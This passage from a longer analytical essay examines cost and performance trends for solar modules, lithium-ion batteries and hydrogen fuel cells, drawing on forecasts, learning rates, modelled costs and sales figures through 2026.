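In 2015 Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules up to 2030. Their method assumes that each year's price change is the historical average plus a random shock. They checked the size of the errors against the histories of other technologies. They estimated a probability of about 5% that modules in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013.

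The published formula and parameters reproduce this figure and also give a forecast for 2026. The median is $0.22 a watt in 2013 dollars, with about a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.09 and $0.53. After adjusting for about 40% US inflation since 2013, the American price of $0.30 is about $0.21 in 2013 dollars, just below the median. The Chinese price of $0.11 is about $0.08, and the forecast gave about an 11% chance of a price that low.

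It isn't obvious which price to compare with the forecast. Farmer and Lafond used a single long-run price series, but tariffs now make panels more expensive in the US than elsewhere. Most of the world's panels come from China, so the Chinese price is probably the better comparison. By that measure, prices have fallen faster than the central forecast but remain well within its range. For modules to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, Chinese prices would have to rise about tenfold in four years, or American ones nearly fourfold. The 5% chance given to that outcome now looks far too high, though it was reasonable in 2015. The forecast range was wide partly because solar prices had strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s.

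One technology is a weak test of a probability forecast, since almost any outcome short of a disaster would have fitted. But the trend held up better than a bottom-up calculation might have suggested. Kavlak and colleagues calculated that cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level if most of the variables in their equation improved by 25%, yield reached 100% and plants became ten times larger. They meant this as an illustration, not a prediction, but Chinese prices are already at about 7% of the 2012 level.

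### Installation, labour and the grid

Besides panels, a solar plant needs inverters (which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current), mounting frames, wiring, land, permits and people. The average cost of installing solar worldwide fell by 87% between 2010 and 2024, to $708 per kilowatt, according to Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*, which uses data from the International Renewable Energy Agency. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* reports that the agency attributes about 60% of the reduction to panels and inverters and 30% to the other parts of the system.

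At $0.11 a watt, panels now make up only about 15% of that $708. Kavlak and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that panels are mass-produced and traded globally, while much of the remaining cost is specific to each site and depends on local wages and rules. Nearly all the innovations they found improved hardware, and the few that sped up paperwork, such as fast-track permits, were mostly recent.

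In the US, the cost of solar electricity rose from 5.9 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, even though module prices were at record lows. PV Tech's *IRENA* attributes the increases in the US and the EU to permitting delays, queues for grid connections and higher costs for the rest of the system. The world average edged up again in 2025, to 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. IRENA's report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), projects that costs will keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before. According to the report, the main constraint in many markets is now the cost of borrowing.

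### How much solar the world might use

An Oxford paper from August 2026, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), estimates with 90% probability that solar will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a median of about 85. A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and 85 of them is about as much useful energy as the world now consumes in a year. The median is higher than the most aggressive scenarios of the International Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel.

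The forecast assumes that solar will follow the same kind of S-curve as earlier technologies. The team fitted one family of lopsided S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and used the regularities in them to project solar's future growth from its growth to date. In tests on past data, the method's central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even for technologies that had reached only 5% of their eventual size.

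The range should be treated with caution because the database includes only technologies that completed their S-curve, so it probably underrepresents those that stalled halfway. The range is also sensitive to modelling choices. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an earlier Oxford thesis, gave a median of about 80 petawatt-hours, with an interval from 13 to 470. At the top of either range, the world would use several times as much energy as it does now, which would require new uses for electricity and enough grid and storage capacity to deliver it, as well as cheap panels.

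## Batteries: fast on price, slow on energy stored

A grid that runs on solar panels needs to store its midday surplus. Lithium-ion batteries, which also power phones, laptops and electric cars, are increasingly used for this. A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, usually one of graphite and one of a metal compound, with a liquid between them. Charging drives lithium ions out of the metal compound, through the liquid and into the graphite. When the battery is in use, the ions return to the metal compound, and electrons flow there through the outside circuit as electric current.

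Batteries are the usual counterexample when someone generalises from chips. In 2013 the physicist Fred Schlachter wrote in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that "there is no Moore's Law for batteries", a line quoted in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*. The Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims used nearly the same words a year later. According to Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014), Mims wrote that the capacity of the best batteries grows just a few percent in a good year, and that this is not exponential growth. Strictly speaking, steady growth of a few percent a year is exponential, but the rate is low. Schlachter and Mims were both writing mainly about the energy a battery holds, and battery prices have improved much faster.

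### Why a battery can't shrink like a transistor

A smaller transistor needs less charge to do its job, whereas charge is what a battery's buyer is paying for. Schlachter's explanation is that electrons take up no space on a chip, while a battery's ions and the electrodes that hold them are large. The part about electrons is slightly off, but as Schlachter points out, a D cell stores more energy than an AA cell simply because it contains more material.

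The energy in a cell is its charge multiplied by its voltage, and chemistry limits both. The voltage depends on how much more strongly lithium binds to one electrode than to the other, and is between 3 and 4 volts for common lithium-ion cells. The charge depends on how many lithium atoms the electrodes can hold, and each atom gives up one electron.

The electrode materials set a theoretical limit on the energy a lithium-ion cell can store per kilogram. Graphite holds one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, so storing one ampere-hour takes 2.7 grams of it. Lithium cobalt oxide, the classic material for the other electrode, needs 3.65 grams if all its lithium takes part. At 3.7 volts, those 6.3 grams store 3.7 watt-hours, or about 580 watt-hours per kilogram. No cell reaches that figure, because removing all the lithium wrecks the oxide's crystal structure. Cobalt oxide cells have traditionally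 used about half of the lithium, which lowers the limit to about 370. Oxides made mostly with nickel can give up nearly three-quarters, for a limit of about 480. These figures leave out the weight of the metal foils, the liquid and the casing.

Engineers can get closer to the limit by increasing the share of active material, but only a change of chemistry can raise the limit itself. Replacing the graphite with plain lithium metal would raise it from 480 by about half, a gain that can't be repeated. In a 2012 essay for the American Physical Society (APS), Schlachter recalled a 2009 symposium at IBM whose message was that no fundamental obstacle prevented batteries with ten times the energy content. The main hope was a cell that reacts lithium with oxygen from the air. By the 2012 meeting, the optimism had almost vanished. A manager at General Motors said the company was not investing in lithium-air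 or lithium-sulphur batteries because it saw no substantial benefit for cars in the foreseeable future.

### Energy density since 1991

The best long record is in Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021). They compiled the specifications of 1,716 lithium-ion cells from 1990 to 2019 and took the 98th percentile of energy density in each year. This tracks the leading edge of the market without letting one outlier set a year's value.

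Between 1991, when lithium-ion cells first went on sale, and 2018, energy stored per litre rose from about 200 watt-hours to over 700, and energy per kilogram rose from about 80 to over 250. Energy per litre grew 4.7% a year (k = 0.046), doubling every 15 years, and energy per kilogram grew 4.3% a year (k = 0.042), doubling every 16 years. Mims's estimate of "just a few percent" was about right. Physics Today contrasts Mims with Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, who put the normal rate at 5 to 10% a year, which is a little high for these cells.

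The leading cells of 2018 already stored more than half of the 480 watt-hours per kilogram that nickel-rich oxides and graphite allow. Doubling their energy density again at the historical rate would take until about 2034 and would slightly exceed that limit. *A forum on batteries* (Zhao, 2020), a panel discussion among battery researchers, similarly describes lithium-ion progress as slowing and performance as approaching some theoretical limits.

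Schlachter calculated how much energy a battery would have to store to match petrol in a car. Petrol holds over 100 times as much energy per kilogram as the 2012 battery pack of the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid. Because electric motors waste much less energy than engines do, a battery would need only about a fifth of petrol's energy per kilogram to give the same range from the same weight. That is still about 2,600 watt-hours per kilogram, more than five times the limit for nickel-rich cells. Schlachter concluded that low energy density and high cost would keep all-electric cars from replacing the main American family car in the foreseeable future.

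The physics in that argument still holds, but the forecast has held up poorly, at least outside the US. In China, electric cars now cost no more than combustion cars in almost all segments (McKerracher 2025, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*). Batteries still store far less energy per kilogram than petrol, but they became cheap enough for carmakers to fit large, heavy ones.

### The price record

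The price of a battery cell with a capacity of one kilowatt-hour fell 97% between 1991 and 2018, from about $7,500 to $181 in 2018 dollars, according to Our World in Data, which uses Ziegler and Trancik's figures. The price halved between 2014 and 2018.

Before that study, it was unclear how fast prices were falling. Ziegler and Trancik found 25 series of cell prices, with yearly declines ranging from 4.8% to 23%. Published learning rates ranged from 14% to 30%. Simple extrapolations of the price series used in earlier studies differed by almost 20 years on when cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour.

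Much of the disagreement came from combining data that weren't comparable, so most of Ziegler and Trancik's work was sorting and cleaning the data. They traced each series to its original source and dropped those that repeated others, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. They converted all prices to 2018 dollars. They separated cylindrical cells, the oldest shape and on average the cheapest per kilowatt-hour, from series covering all shapes, and averaged the reliable series where they overlapped. They used one-off prices only as a check, partly because university researchers buying a handful of cells pay far more than a laptop maker does. The result still tracks prices, not production costs, which companies seldom publish.

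From 1992 to 2016 the price of all types of cell fell by 13.1% a year (k = 0.14), and the price of cylindrical cells by 13.3%. The learning rate was 20% for all types but 24% for cylindrical cells, because the market for all types grew by 4.1 orders of magnitude (about 13.6 doublings) and the market for cylindrical cells by only 3.4 (about 11.3 doublings). Nearly the same price fall spread over fewer doublings gives a higher learning rate. A learning rate therefore depends partly on which production the researcher counts, and there is no obviously right choice, since makers of flat cells surely learned something from makers of round ones.

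Ziegler and Trancik also found that prices fell 40% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. Patent filings fitted prices slightly better than either time or production did, but all three rose together, so they are hard to separate, as Wright's law and Moore's law usually are.

Price per kilowatt-hour also misses part of the improvement, because a kilowatt-hour in a small battery is worth more to a phone maker than one in a big battery. To allow for this, Ziegler and Trancik defined the service a cell provides as its energy capacity multiplied by its energy density:

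price per service = (price / energy capacity) × (1 / energy density)

On this measure the decline is 17.1% a year instead of 13.1%, and the learning rate is 27% instead of 20%. Because the two terms multiply, their exponential rates add, so 0.14 for price and roughly 0.046 for energy density make about 0.19. Giving both terms equal weight is an assumption, as acknowledged in the study. It seems to overvalue energy density for a stationary battery beside a solar farm, where size matters much less.

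Higher energy density also lowers the price per kilowatt-hour directly, because each kilowatt-hour needs less material and casing. At 80 watt-hours per kilogram, the 1991 price works out at about $600 per kilogram of battery. At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the 2018 price is about $45. The 41-fold fall in price per kilowatt-hour therefore combines a threefold gain in energy per kilogram with a 13-fold fall in the price per kilogram. This split is approximate because it pairs average prices with the energy density of leading cells. Solar panels followed a similar pattern, with most of the saving coming from making each square metre cheaper rather than getting more power out of it.

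### Phones and laptops paid first

At the 1991 price, a phone battery holding 5 watt-hours would have cost about $38, which the buyer of an expensive gadget might accept. The cells for an electric car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery would have cost $450,000. Lithium-ion producers therefore needed customers who used little capacity per device and would pay a lot for low weight, and they found them in makers of portable electronics. By 2018 the cells for the same car cost about $11,000.

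*The Electric Battery*, a book chapter on the technology's history, says that batteries improved slowly in the twentieth century until laptops and mobile phones became widespread. Schlachter notes that most electric cars on sale in 2012 used lithium-ion technology pioneered for those devices. Japan's trade ministry began reporting the price of car cells separately that year, and until 2015 that price fell considerably faster than most of the other prices Ziegler and Trancik collected.

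Chips plausibly helped batteries by creating demand for them. Without cheap processors there would have been no mass market for phones and laptops, and expensive lithium-ion cells would have had far fewer buyers. This is hard to prove because the price series starts when the product went on sale, so there is no earlier period to compare. Lead-acid batteries, the kind that start ordinary cars, offer a weak comparison. Ziegler and Trancik cite an earlier estimate, based mainly on lead-acid, that the cost of stored energy fell by about 3% a year, against 13% for lithium-ion. But lead-acid is a much older technology with a different chemistry, so demand from electronics explains only some unknown part of the gap.

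More efficient chips also made weak batteries more useful. Mims observed that when the battery breakthrough they were waiting for didn't come, engineers made their devices more efficient instead. Falling energy use per calculation considerably lengthened laptop battery life, even in years when the battery barely improved.

Ziegler and Trancik suggest that battery prices could have fallen faster if electronics had not also required small, light cells, and that batteries for the grid, where weight hardly matters, might therefore get cheaper more quickly. Events since then are consistent with this. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that batteries for stationary storage became the cheapest segment of the market for the first time in 2025. But their price fell 45% in a single year, which is too sudden to be mostly engineering. McKerracher,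 who works at the same research company, estimates that China made 557 gigawatt-hours of storage cells in 2025, over twice what the whole world installed.

### The price rise of 2026

BloombergNEF has tracked the price of complete battery packs since 2010. The average was $117 per kilowatt-hour in its latest survey, published on 1 December 2026, up 5% from $111 in 2025. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that packs are still 92% cheaper than in 2010 after inflation, and that the price has risen in only one other year. That rise came in 2022, when raw materials became much more expensive.

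Storage batteries account for most of the increase. Their price rose 23% to $89 per kWh, while packs for electric cars rose only 2% to $104, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The glut of storage cells had turned into a shortage. BloombergNEF expected the world to install 45% more storage in 2026 than in 2025, according to Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*. Chinese manufacturers, led by CATL and EVE Energy, were raising their cell prices by September, according to Xiao (2026), in *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*. Storage packs still cost about a third less than in 2024, because their price had fallen 45% the year before.

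Governments also added to the price. Kothari explains in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that BloombergNEF's figures include tariffs and transport, so a new import duty raises them even if the battery itself is no more expensive. The average pack price rose 16% to $145 in North America, because of tariffs and the cost of moving production to the US. In Europe, where Chinese suppliers were competing for customers, it fell 4% to $130. China remained the cheapest market at $88, but its prices rose 2%. 陆 (2026) reports in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* that the Chinese government cut its tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6% in April and will abolish it in January 2027. The government also introduced a 2% consumption tax in September, which will double a year later.

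The 92% fall in price from 2010 to 2026 works out at about 15% a year (k = 0.16). Other estimates for electric car batteries are similar. *Solving humanity's grand challenges* cites one of about 14% a year for 2007 to 2011 and another of 16% for 2007 to 2020.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | k | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, leading cells | 1991–2018 | +4.3% | 0.042 | 16 years |
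| Energy per litre, leading cells | 1991–2018 | +4.7% | 0.046 | 15 years |
| Cell price per kilowatt-hour | 1992–2016 | −13% | 0.14 | 4.9 years |
| Cell price per unit of service | 1992–2016 | −17% | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| Pack price per kilowatt-hour | 2010–2026 | −15% | 0.16 | 4.4 years |

Battery prices have fallen faster than solar panel prices, for which k is about 0.10, but roughly half as fast as transistor counts have grown.

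One bad year is weak evidence about a trend like this. The price has risen twice in sixteen years, which is about what Farmer and Lafond's random-shock model would produce if the price fell by an average of 0.16 a year on the logarithmic scale and the shocks had a standard deviation of about 0.14. Swings of that size look normal for batteries. According to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), the price fell 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. It then rose in 2026.

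The trend may have slowed. Prices fell by about 16% a year between 2010 and 2023 but by only about 8% a year in the three years since. With shocks as large as these, a three-year spell that slow would happen by chance about one time in eight even if the trend hadn't changed. From $117, ten more years of 15% annual declines would bring the price to about $23, while ten years of 8% declines would bring it to about $50.

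Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on the battery supply chain, expects something in between. She told Kothari that steep price drops happen in an industry's early years, and that shifts in supply, demand and policy are typically "not enough to impact the trajectory over a five- or ten-year time frame". BloombergNEF expects prices to start falling again in 2027, though more gradually than in the past. A year ago it wrongly forecast a further fall in 2026. The Volta Foundation made the same mistake in January, when it predicted packs below $100, according to Batteries International's *Lithium battery packs to breach $100 per kWh* (2026). Both forecasts failed because of demand and taxes, which can't be predicted from a trend in technology.

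### Raw materials as a floor

A battery's price can't fall below the cost of its materials, which depends more on mining and commodity markets than on engineering. In 2022 most cells outside China relied on nickel, manganese and cobalt, and a jump in metal prices directly raised battery prices. In 2025 the price of cobalt rose sharply after the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports, and lithium's rose a little, yet battery prices fell. McKerracher attributes the fall to long-term contracts, hedging and a shift to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a chemistry that contains no nickel or cobalt.

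Buyers who switch from nickel-based cells to LFP accept less energy per kilogram to save money. In BloombergNEF's 2025 survey, LFP packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour and nickel-manganese-cobalt packs $128. Switching to LFP lowered the minimum price, but a manufacturer can make that switch only once.

LFP cells still need lithium, and chemistry sets the minimum amount just as it sets the limit on energy density. At 3.2 volts, a kilowatt-hour needs at least 0.43 kilograms of lithium carbonate, the form in which most manufacturers buy lithium. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice-president at the Chinese energy company Envision, told 陆 that the price had dropped from a high of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, the minimum lithium for a kilowatt-hour cost about $13 at the high and costs about $5 now. LFP cells sell for $58 a kilowatt-hour, so the drop equals about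 14% of their price. Tian estimated that it would cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%, which is plausible because real cells use more than the theoretical minimum.

Lithium is a modest part of the price of a battery pack at $117 per kilowatt-hour. If packs fell to $23, the minimum lithium they need would account for about a fifth of the price at today's lithium carbonate price and more than half at the recent high. The rest would have to cover graphite, copper, aluminium, the casing and the factory. A 15% yearly fall could not continue much beyond that point with this chemistry. Sodium is far more abundant and could replace lithium, and Chinese manufacturers already sell sodium-ion cells. BloombergNEF first included these cells in its survey in 2026, at $80 per kilowatt-hour, so for now they cost over a third more than the LFP cells they are meant to undercut.

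## Fuel cells: improvement without a mass market

Storing more energy in a battery takes a bigger battery, because it contains all the materials that react. A fuel cell draws hydrogen from a tank and oxygen from the air, so a vehicle can go farther by carrying a bigger tank. This is the main reason carmakers have kept working on fuel cells while batteries have come to dominate the market.

In the fuel cells used in vehicles, hydrogen flows to one side of a plastic membrane about 15 micrometres thick, where a platinum catalyst splits each hydrogen atom into a proton and an electron. The membrane lets the protons through but blocks the electrons, which travel round an outside circuit as current. On the other side, more platinum helps the protons and electrons combine with oxygen to form water. One cell produces only about 0.7 volts at full power, so manufacturers press hundreds of them together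 into a stack. The stack also needs an air compressor, humidifiers, pumps and a cooling system, which engineers call the balance of plant. The vehicle also needs a tank that holds hydrogen at very high pressure.

Platinum is the hardest cost to reduce. *Heavy-Duty Fuel Cell System Cost* (Gibbons and Kleen, 2026) describes a 275-kilowatt system for a long-haul truck, modelled for the US Department of Energy (DOE). The system has 52.5 square metres of active membrane with 0.35 milligrams of platinum per square centimetre, or about 184 grams in all. At the paper's assumed price of $1,500 a troy ounce, the platinum alone costs about $32 per kilowatt, more than half the DOE's ultimate target of $60 per kilowatt for the whole system.

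A bigger factory doesn't make platinum cheaper, and using less of it tends to shorten the stack's life. The modelled catalyst loses half its active surface over 25,000 hours of driving, so the designers fit 67% more membrane than the truck would need when new. The membrane is a speciality material, and Gibbons and Kleen raised its assumed ingredient prices by 30% after hearing from industry. Compressors and pumps are older machinery, and some wear out before the truck does.

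### Power per dollar

In Triulzi and Magee's dataset of 30 technologies, fuel cells improve at k = 0.144, twice the rate of batteries (0.07) and faster than solar panels (0.095). But the dataset measures fuel cells in kilowatts per dollar and batteries in energy per kilogram. On price, batteries have improved at about the same rate as the dataset's fuel cells.

The fuel cell figure also rests on five data points, from 1970 to 1996. They lie close to an exponential curve (R² = 0.99), but the series ends 17 years before Hyundai introduced its first mass-produced hydrogen car. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found good exponential fits for all 28 technologies they studied, so the fuel cell fit is not unusual. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, say that a performance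 measure should include the factors that affect buyers' decisions. Kilowatts per dollar leaves out durability, which matters a lot to truck buyers.

Durability has improved quickly. According to DOE's *Fact of the Month April 2018* (2018), it had risen fourfold since 2006, to the equivalent of 120,000 miles. That is roughly 12% a year. Efficiency has much less room to grow. Gibbons and Kleen put the truck system's peak efficiency at 64.5%, against a target of 68%, and note that running the cells more efficiently wears out the catalyst faster.

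### Modelled costs

The best-known cost figures come from the DOE, whose analysts design a system around the best laboratory parts and estimate what it would cost to mass-produce. Their estimate for a car's fuel cell system fell from $275 per kilowatt in 2002 to $49 in 2011, or 17% a year, which is faster than the decline for batteries.

The decline then nearly stopped. At 500,000 systems a year, the *Fuel Cell System Cost* papers gave estimates of $51 in 2010 (Spendelow and Marcinkoski), $55 in 2014 (Spendelow and Marcinkoski) and $53 in 2016 (Wilson, Marcinkoski and Papageorgopoulos). The DOE's 2018 announcement of a 60% fall since 2006, to between $45 and $50, is accurate, but the estimates had already reached that level by 2011.

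These figures are cost estimates, not prices. In 2014 Spendelow and Marcinkoski also estimated that the technology carmakers planned to sell around 2016 would cost about $280 per kilowatt at 20,000 systems a year, five times the headline figure. Padgett and Kleen (2020), in *Early Market Transportation Fuel Cell Cost*, estimated that the real volume around 2018 was only 3,000 systems a year, at a cost of $165 per kilowatt.

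A modelled cost at 100,000 systems a year assumes that the factory and its customers already exist. For trucks, Gibbons and Kleen estimate $146 per kilowatt at 100,000 systems a year, $155 at 50,000 and $282 at 1,000. Manufacturers can currently make fewer than 1,000 a year. One hundred thousand equals more than a third of the number of heavy diesel trucks sold in the US in 2023, and truck operators won't buy that many systems until the price has fallen.

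Even the $282 figure assumes parts that have worked in a laboratory but not yet together in a commercial truck. No one has confirmed the assumed rate of catalyst wear in a full stack or on the road. The estimate uses a single platinum price and leaves out the hydrogen tank, the battery that works alongside the fuel cell, the power converter and the truck maker's markup. A related DOE analysis, *2030 fuel cell stack manufacturing capacities*, assumes that factories keep waste to the lowest level they could achieve.

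Modelled costs still help track improvements in the design because they hold production volume constant. At 50,000 trucks a year, the estimate fell from $198 in 2021 to $155 in 2024, about 8% a year. By the platinum calculation above, using less of the metal accounts for about $9 of the latest $18 fall. Some of the rest came from a more accurate count of the pumps and filters a truck would need to replace, rather than from a better fuel cell. Reaching the 2030 target of $80 at 100,000 trucks a year would take a fall of about 10% a year.

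### Prices people paid

Japan has the best record of actual prices. Since 2009, companies there have sold home units of up to one kilowatt that turn natural gas into hydrogen, generate electricity from it and use the waste heat. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2016), in *Analysis of Fuel Cell Markets in Japan and the US*, found that the price fell from about $34,700 in 2009 to $20,000 in 2013, before subsidies and installation. The price fell 13% a year, the same as for lithium-ion cells, but the learning rate was only 12% per doubling of cumulative production. The annual fall was fast because sales started from almost nothing, so cumulative production could double about once a year.

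To explain the fall, Wei and colleagues used a factory cost model and doubled its estimates to allow for overheads and profit. The result was 28% below the real price in 2009, when the two main companies made about 1,300 units, and only 3% below it in 2013, when they made 15,000. The close match in 2013 partly reflects the assumed markup, so it's weak evidence that the model is right. They attributed a 23% saving to larger volume, 19% to better design and 7% to everything else, including competition. Compounded, these savings give the total of 42%. The design changes included 20% less platinum and, at Toshiba, 40% fewer components.

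The learning rate also depends on the starting year used to calculate it. The published version of the study, *Experience curve development and cost reduction disaggregation for fuel cell markets* (2017), gives 18% for 2005 to 2015, a period that includes the pilot phase. Japan's government was aiming for 5.3 million units by 2030, at $5,000 each including installation. At a 12% learning rate, selling that many units would lower the price only to about $8,000 to $10,000, excluding installation.

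California's subsidised fuel cells, mostly large units for businesses, hardly got cheaper. Wei and colleagues found learning rates of 0 to 5% between 2001 and 2014. Systems from Bloom Energy, the main supplier, still cost about $10,000 per kilowatt installed after roughly 100 megawatts of cumulative sales. Wei and colleagues suggest that Bloom faced little competition and that American manufacturers were trying to recover their investment. Installation, which varied from site to site, made up 20 to 30% of the installed cost of Bloom's systems.

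The National Fuel Cell Research Center's *Stationary Fuel Cell Cost Trends* (2018) shows a much more favorable trend, with average installed costs falling more than 70% between 2009 and 2017. It covers three more years than the California data and weights each manufacturer by the capacity it installed, so a shift towards cheaper suppliers would lower the average. It gives costs only relative to 2009, so it is hard to check against California's dollar figures. I give the California data more weight because they come from a public database of individual projects.

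| System | Units a year | Dollars per kilowatt | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, laboratory parts, 2014 | 500,000 | 55 | Modelled |
| Car, parts due on sale in 2016 | 20,000 | 280 | Modelled |
| Car, on sale around 2018 | 3,000 | 165 | Estimated at real volume |
| Truck, laboratory parts, 2024 | 100,000 | 146 | Modelled |
| Truck, laboratory parts, 2024 | 1,000 | 282 | Modelled |
| Large unit, California, to 2014 | about 100 | about 10,000 | Paid, with installation |
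| Home unit, Japan, 2013 | 15,000 | 20,000 or more | Paid, without installation |

The last two rows include equipment for making hydrogen from natural gas. Vehicles don't carry this equipment, so only part of the gap comes from the difference between models and prices.

### Forecast and actual sales of fuel cell vehicles

World sales of fuel cell vehicles peaked at 20,704 in 2022, according to Hydrogen Industry Leaders' *Global Hydrogen Car Sales Plunge 27% in First Half of 2025* (2025). Sales were 16,011 in 2025, up from 2024. SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026) attributes part of the rise to Chinese customers buying before a tax change. electrive's *Global H₂ vehicle sales rise by nearly 25%* (2026) reports that 7,797 of the vehicles sold in 2025 were Chinese commercial vehicles. Hyundai sold 6,861, Toyota 1,168 and Honda 185.

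S&P Global Mobility (2025) lowered its forecast of 2025 demand for fuel cell stacks by more than a third between March and October. It still expected sales of fuel cell cars and other light vehicles to grow from about 9,200 in 2025 to 220,000 in 2037, or 30% a year.

Global sales of fuel cell vehicles totaled 4,643 in the first half of 2026, according to SNE Research's *Global FCEV Sales Reach 4,643 Units in H1 2026, Up 13.0% YoY* (2026). Hyundai sold 3,337 of them, mostly its new Nexo in South Korea. Toyota sold 306, less than half as many as a year earlier, and Honda sold 79. Sales in Europe totaled 14. The Korean market depends on subsidies, and Linders's *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea* (2026) reports a proposal to cut them in 2027.

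Most of the companies that sell fuel cell cars are continuing with the technology. Hyundai is building a fuel cell factory, Toyota is developing a new system with BMW, which plans to start series production in 2028, and Honda plans to mass-produce its own module in the 2027 financial year. Stellantis, however, ended its hydrogen programme in July 2025, and General Motors stopped developing new fuel cells a few months later.

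### Why a good learning rate gives a slow fall

Fuel cell vehicles show how Wright's law works when few people buy the product. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted almost 130,000 of them on the road at the end of 2025, close to the number ever sold. At the 2025 sales rate of 16,011 a year, doubling that total would take about eight years. If the learning rate is 20%, cost would fall by 20% over those eight years, or 2.7% a year. That is the learning rate for lithium-ion cells, and an earlier study cited by Wei and colleagues found a similar rate, 21%, for vehicle fuel cells. Lithium-ion production doubled about every 1.8 years between 1992 and 2016, so the same learning rate implies a fall of about 12% a year, close to the actual 13%.

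At the sales pace of early 2026, the doubling would take 14 years and cost would fall by 1.6% a year. The IEA expects the fleet to triple by 2030, mainly because of policy in China and South Korea. Even then, cost would fall by only about 7% a year.

This arithmetic assumes that Wright's law holds for fuel cells, and the evidence is mixed. Japan's home units fit it well. California's large units didn't get cheaper as sales grew, and the DOE's modelled cost fell by more than 80% before carmakers were selling fuel cell cars in any number. That fall came from research and didn't lower the price buyers paid. Research seems able to improve the design without a market, but someone still has to build the larger factories. Makers of phones and laptops bought expensive lithium-ion cells for years before cars needed them. Fuel cells found only small markets of this kind, such as forklifts and backup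 power.

### Learning by parts

The forecast also depends on whose production is counted. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examined this for electrolysers, which are fuel cells in reverse, using electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They divided project costs into the stack, the balance of plant, and engineering and construction. Because reliable measurements don't exist, they assumed a learning rate of 20% for the stack and 10% for the rest. Their results therefore show how much a forecast depends on its structure, but not which structure is right.

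The world had installed 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, nearly all of them an older type that uses a liquid alkaline solution. About 1 gigawatt used a platinum-and-iridium membrane design much like a vehicle fuel cell. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of the installed total, an 8.6-fold increase. If the cost of membrane stacks falls only with their own production, bringing it from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take growth from 1 gigawatt to about 9 and $3 billion of spending. If the two types share one learning curve, the total has to grow from 24 gigawatts to about 200, which would take $60 billion.

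A learning curve shared by membrane and alkaline electrolysers makes progress in membrane electrolysers look slower. It treats their makers as having already learned from decades of alkaline production, so each further doubling needs far more new equipment. A forecaster can therefore get a fast or a slow fall in cost by choosing what to count. The same choice comes up with fuel cells, where Bloom's ceramic cells run hot on natural gas and have little in common with the platinum-based cells in trucks.

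Atouife and Jenkins think much of the learning that lowers costs outside the stack may be local, since it depends on permits, wages and builders' experience. If it is, the US would have to install about 54 gigawatts itself to bring those costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning is global, the world would have to install 189 gigawatts, but the US could benefit from other countries' projects.

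The two rates also imply that a whole system's learning rate falls over time. In the DOE's truck design the stack makes up about 60% of the cost. With learning rates of 20% for the stack and 10% for everything else, the first doubling would cut the system's cost by 16%. After ten doublings the stack would be about a third of the cost, and the next doubling would save only 13%. In Japan's home units the stack was already down to about a tenth of the modelled cost by 2013, so even a free stack would have made little difference to the price.

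### Trucks and stationary power

Supporters of fuel cells often reply that cars were the wrong market. A long-haul truck uses about 2 kilowatt-hours a mile, so a 650-mile range would need more than 5 tonnes of lithium-ion cells at 250 watt-hours per kilogram, which displaces cargo. Refuelling with hydrogen is also fast, and trucks on fixed routes need fewer stations than private cars do. Transport Topics' *Manufacturers Strive to Strengthen Hydrogen Fuel Cell Tech* reports that Cellcentric, a joint venture of Daimler Truck and Volvo, is developing a 375-kilowatt fuel cell system for a 650-mile range. Toyota and the Swedish truck maker Scania are starting a trial of fuel cell trucks, according to Vimal's *Toyota and Scania partner to trial hydrogen fuel cell trucks* (2026).

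The physical argument is sound, but so far truck buyers have mostly chosen batteries over fuel cells. Fuel cell truck sales fell 55% in the first half of 2026, to about 530, while battery truck sales reached 158,000 (Bergenson, 2026, *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge*). China accounted for 95% of the fuel cell trucks. SNE Research found that Chinese buyers had brought orders forward before a subsidy programme ended in late 2025, which explains some of the fall. According to the IEA, a new programme with $1.1 billion in funding aims for 100,000 fuel cell vehicles in China by 2030. In Europe, operators have cancelled hydrogen bus pilots (Brown, 2026, *Hydrogen Fuel Cell Mobility Shifts to Heavy-Duty Trucks and Buses*).

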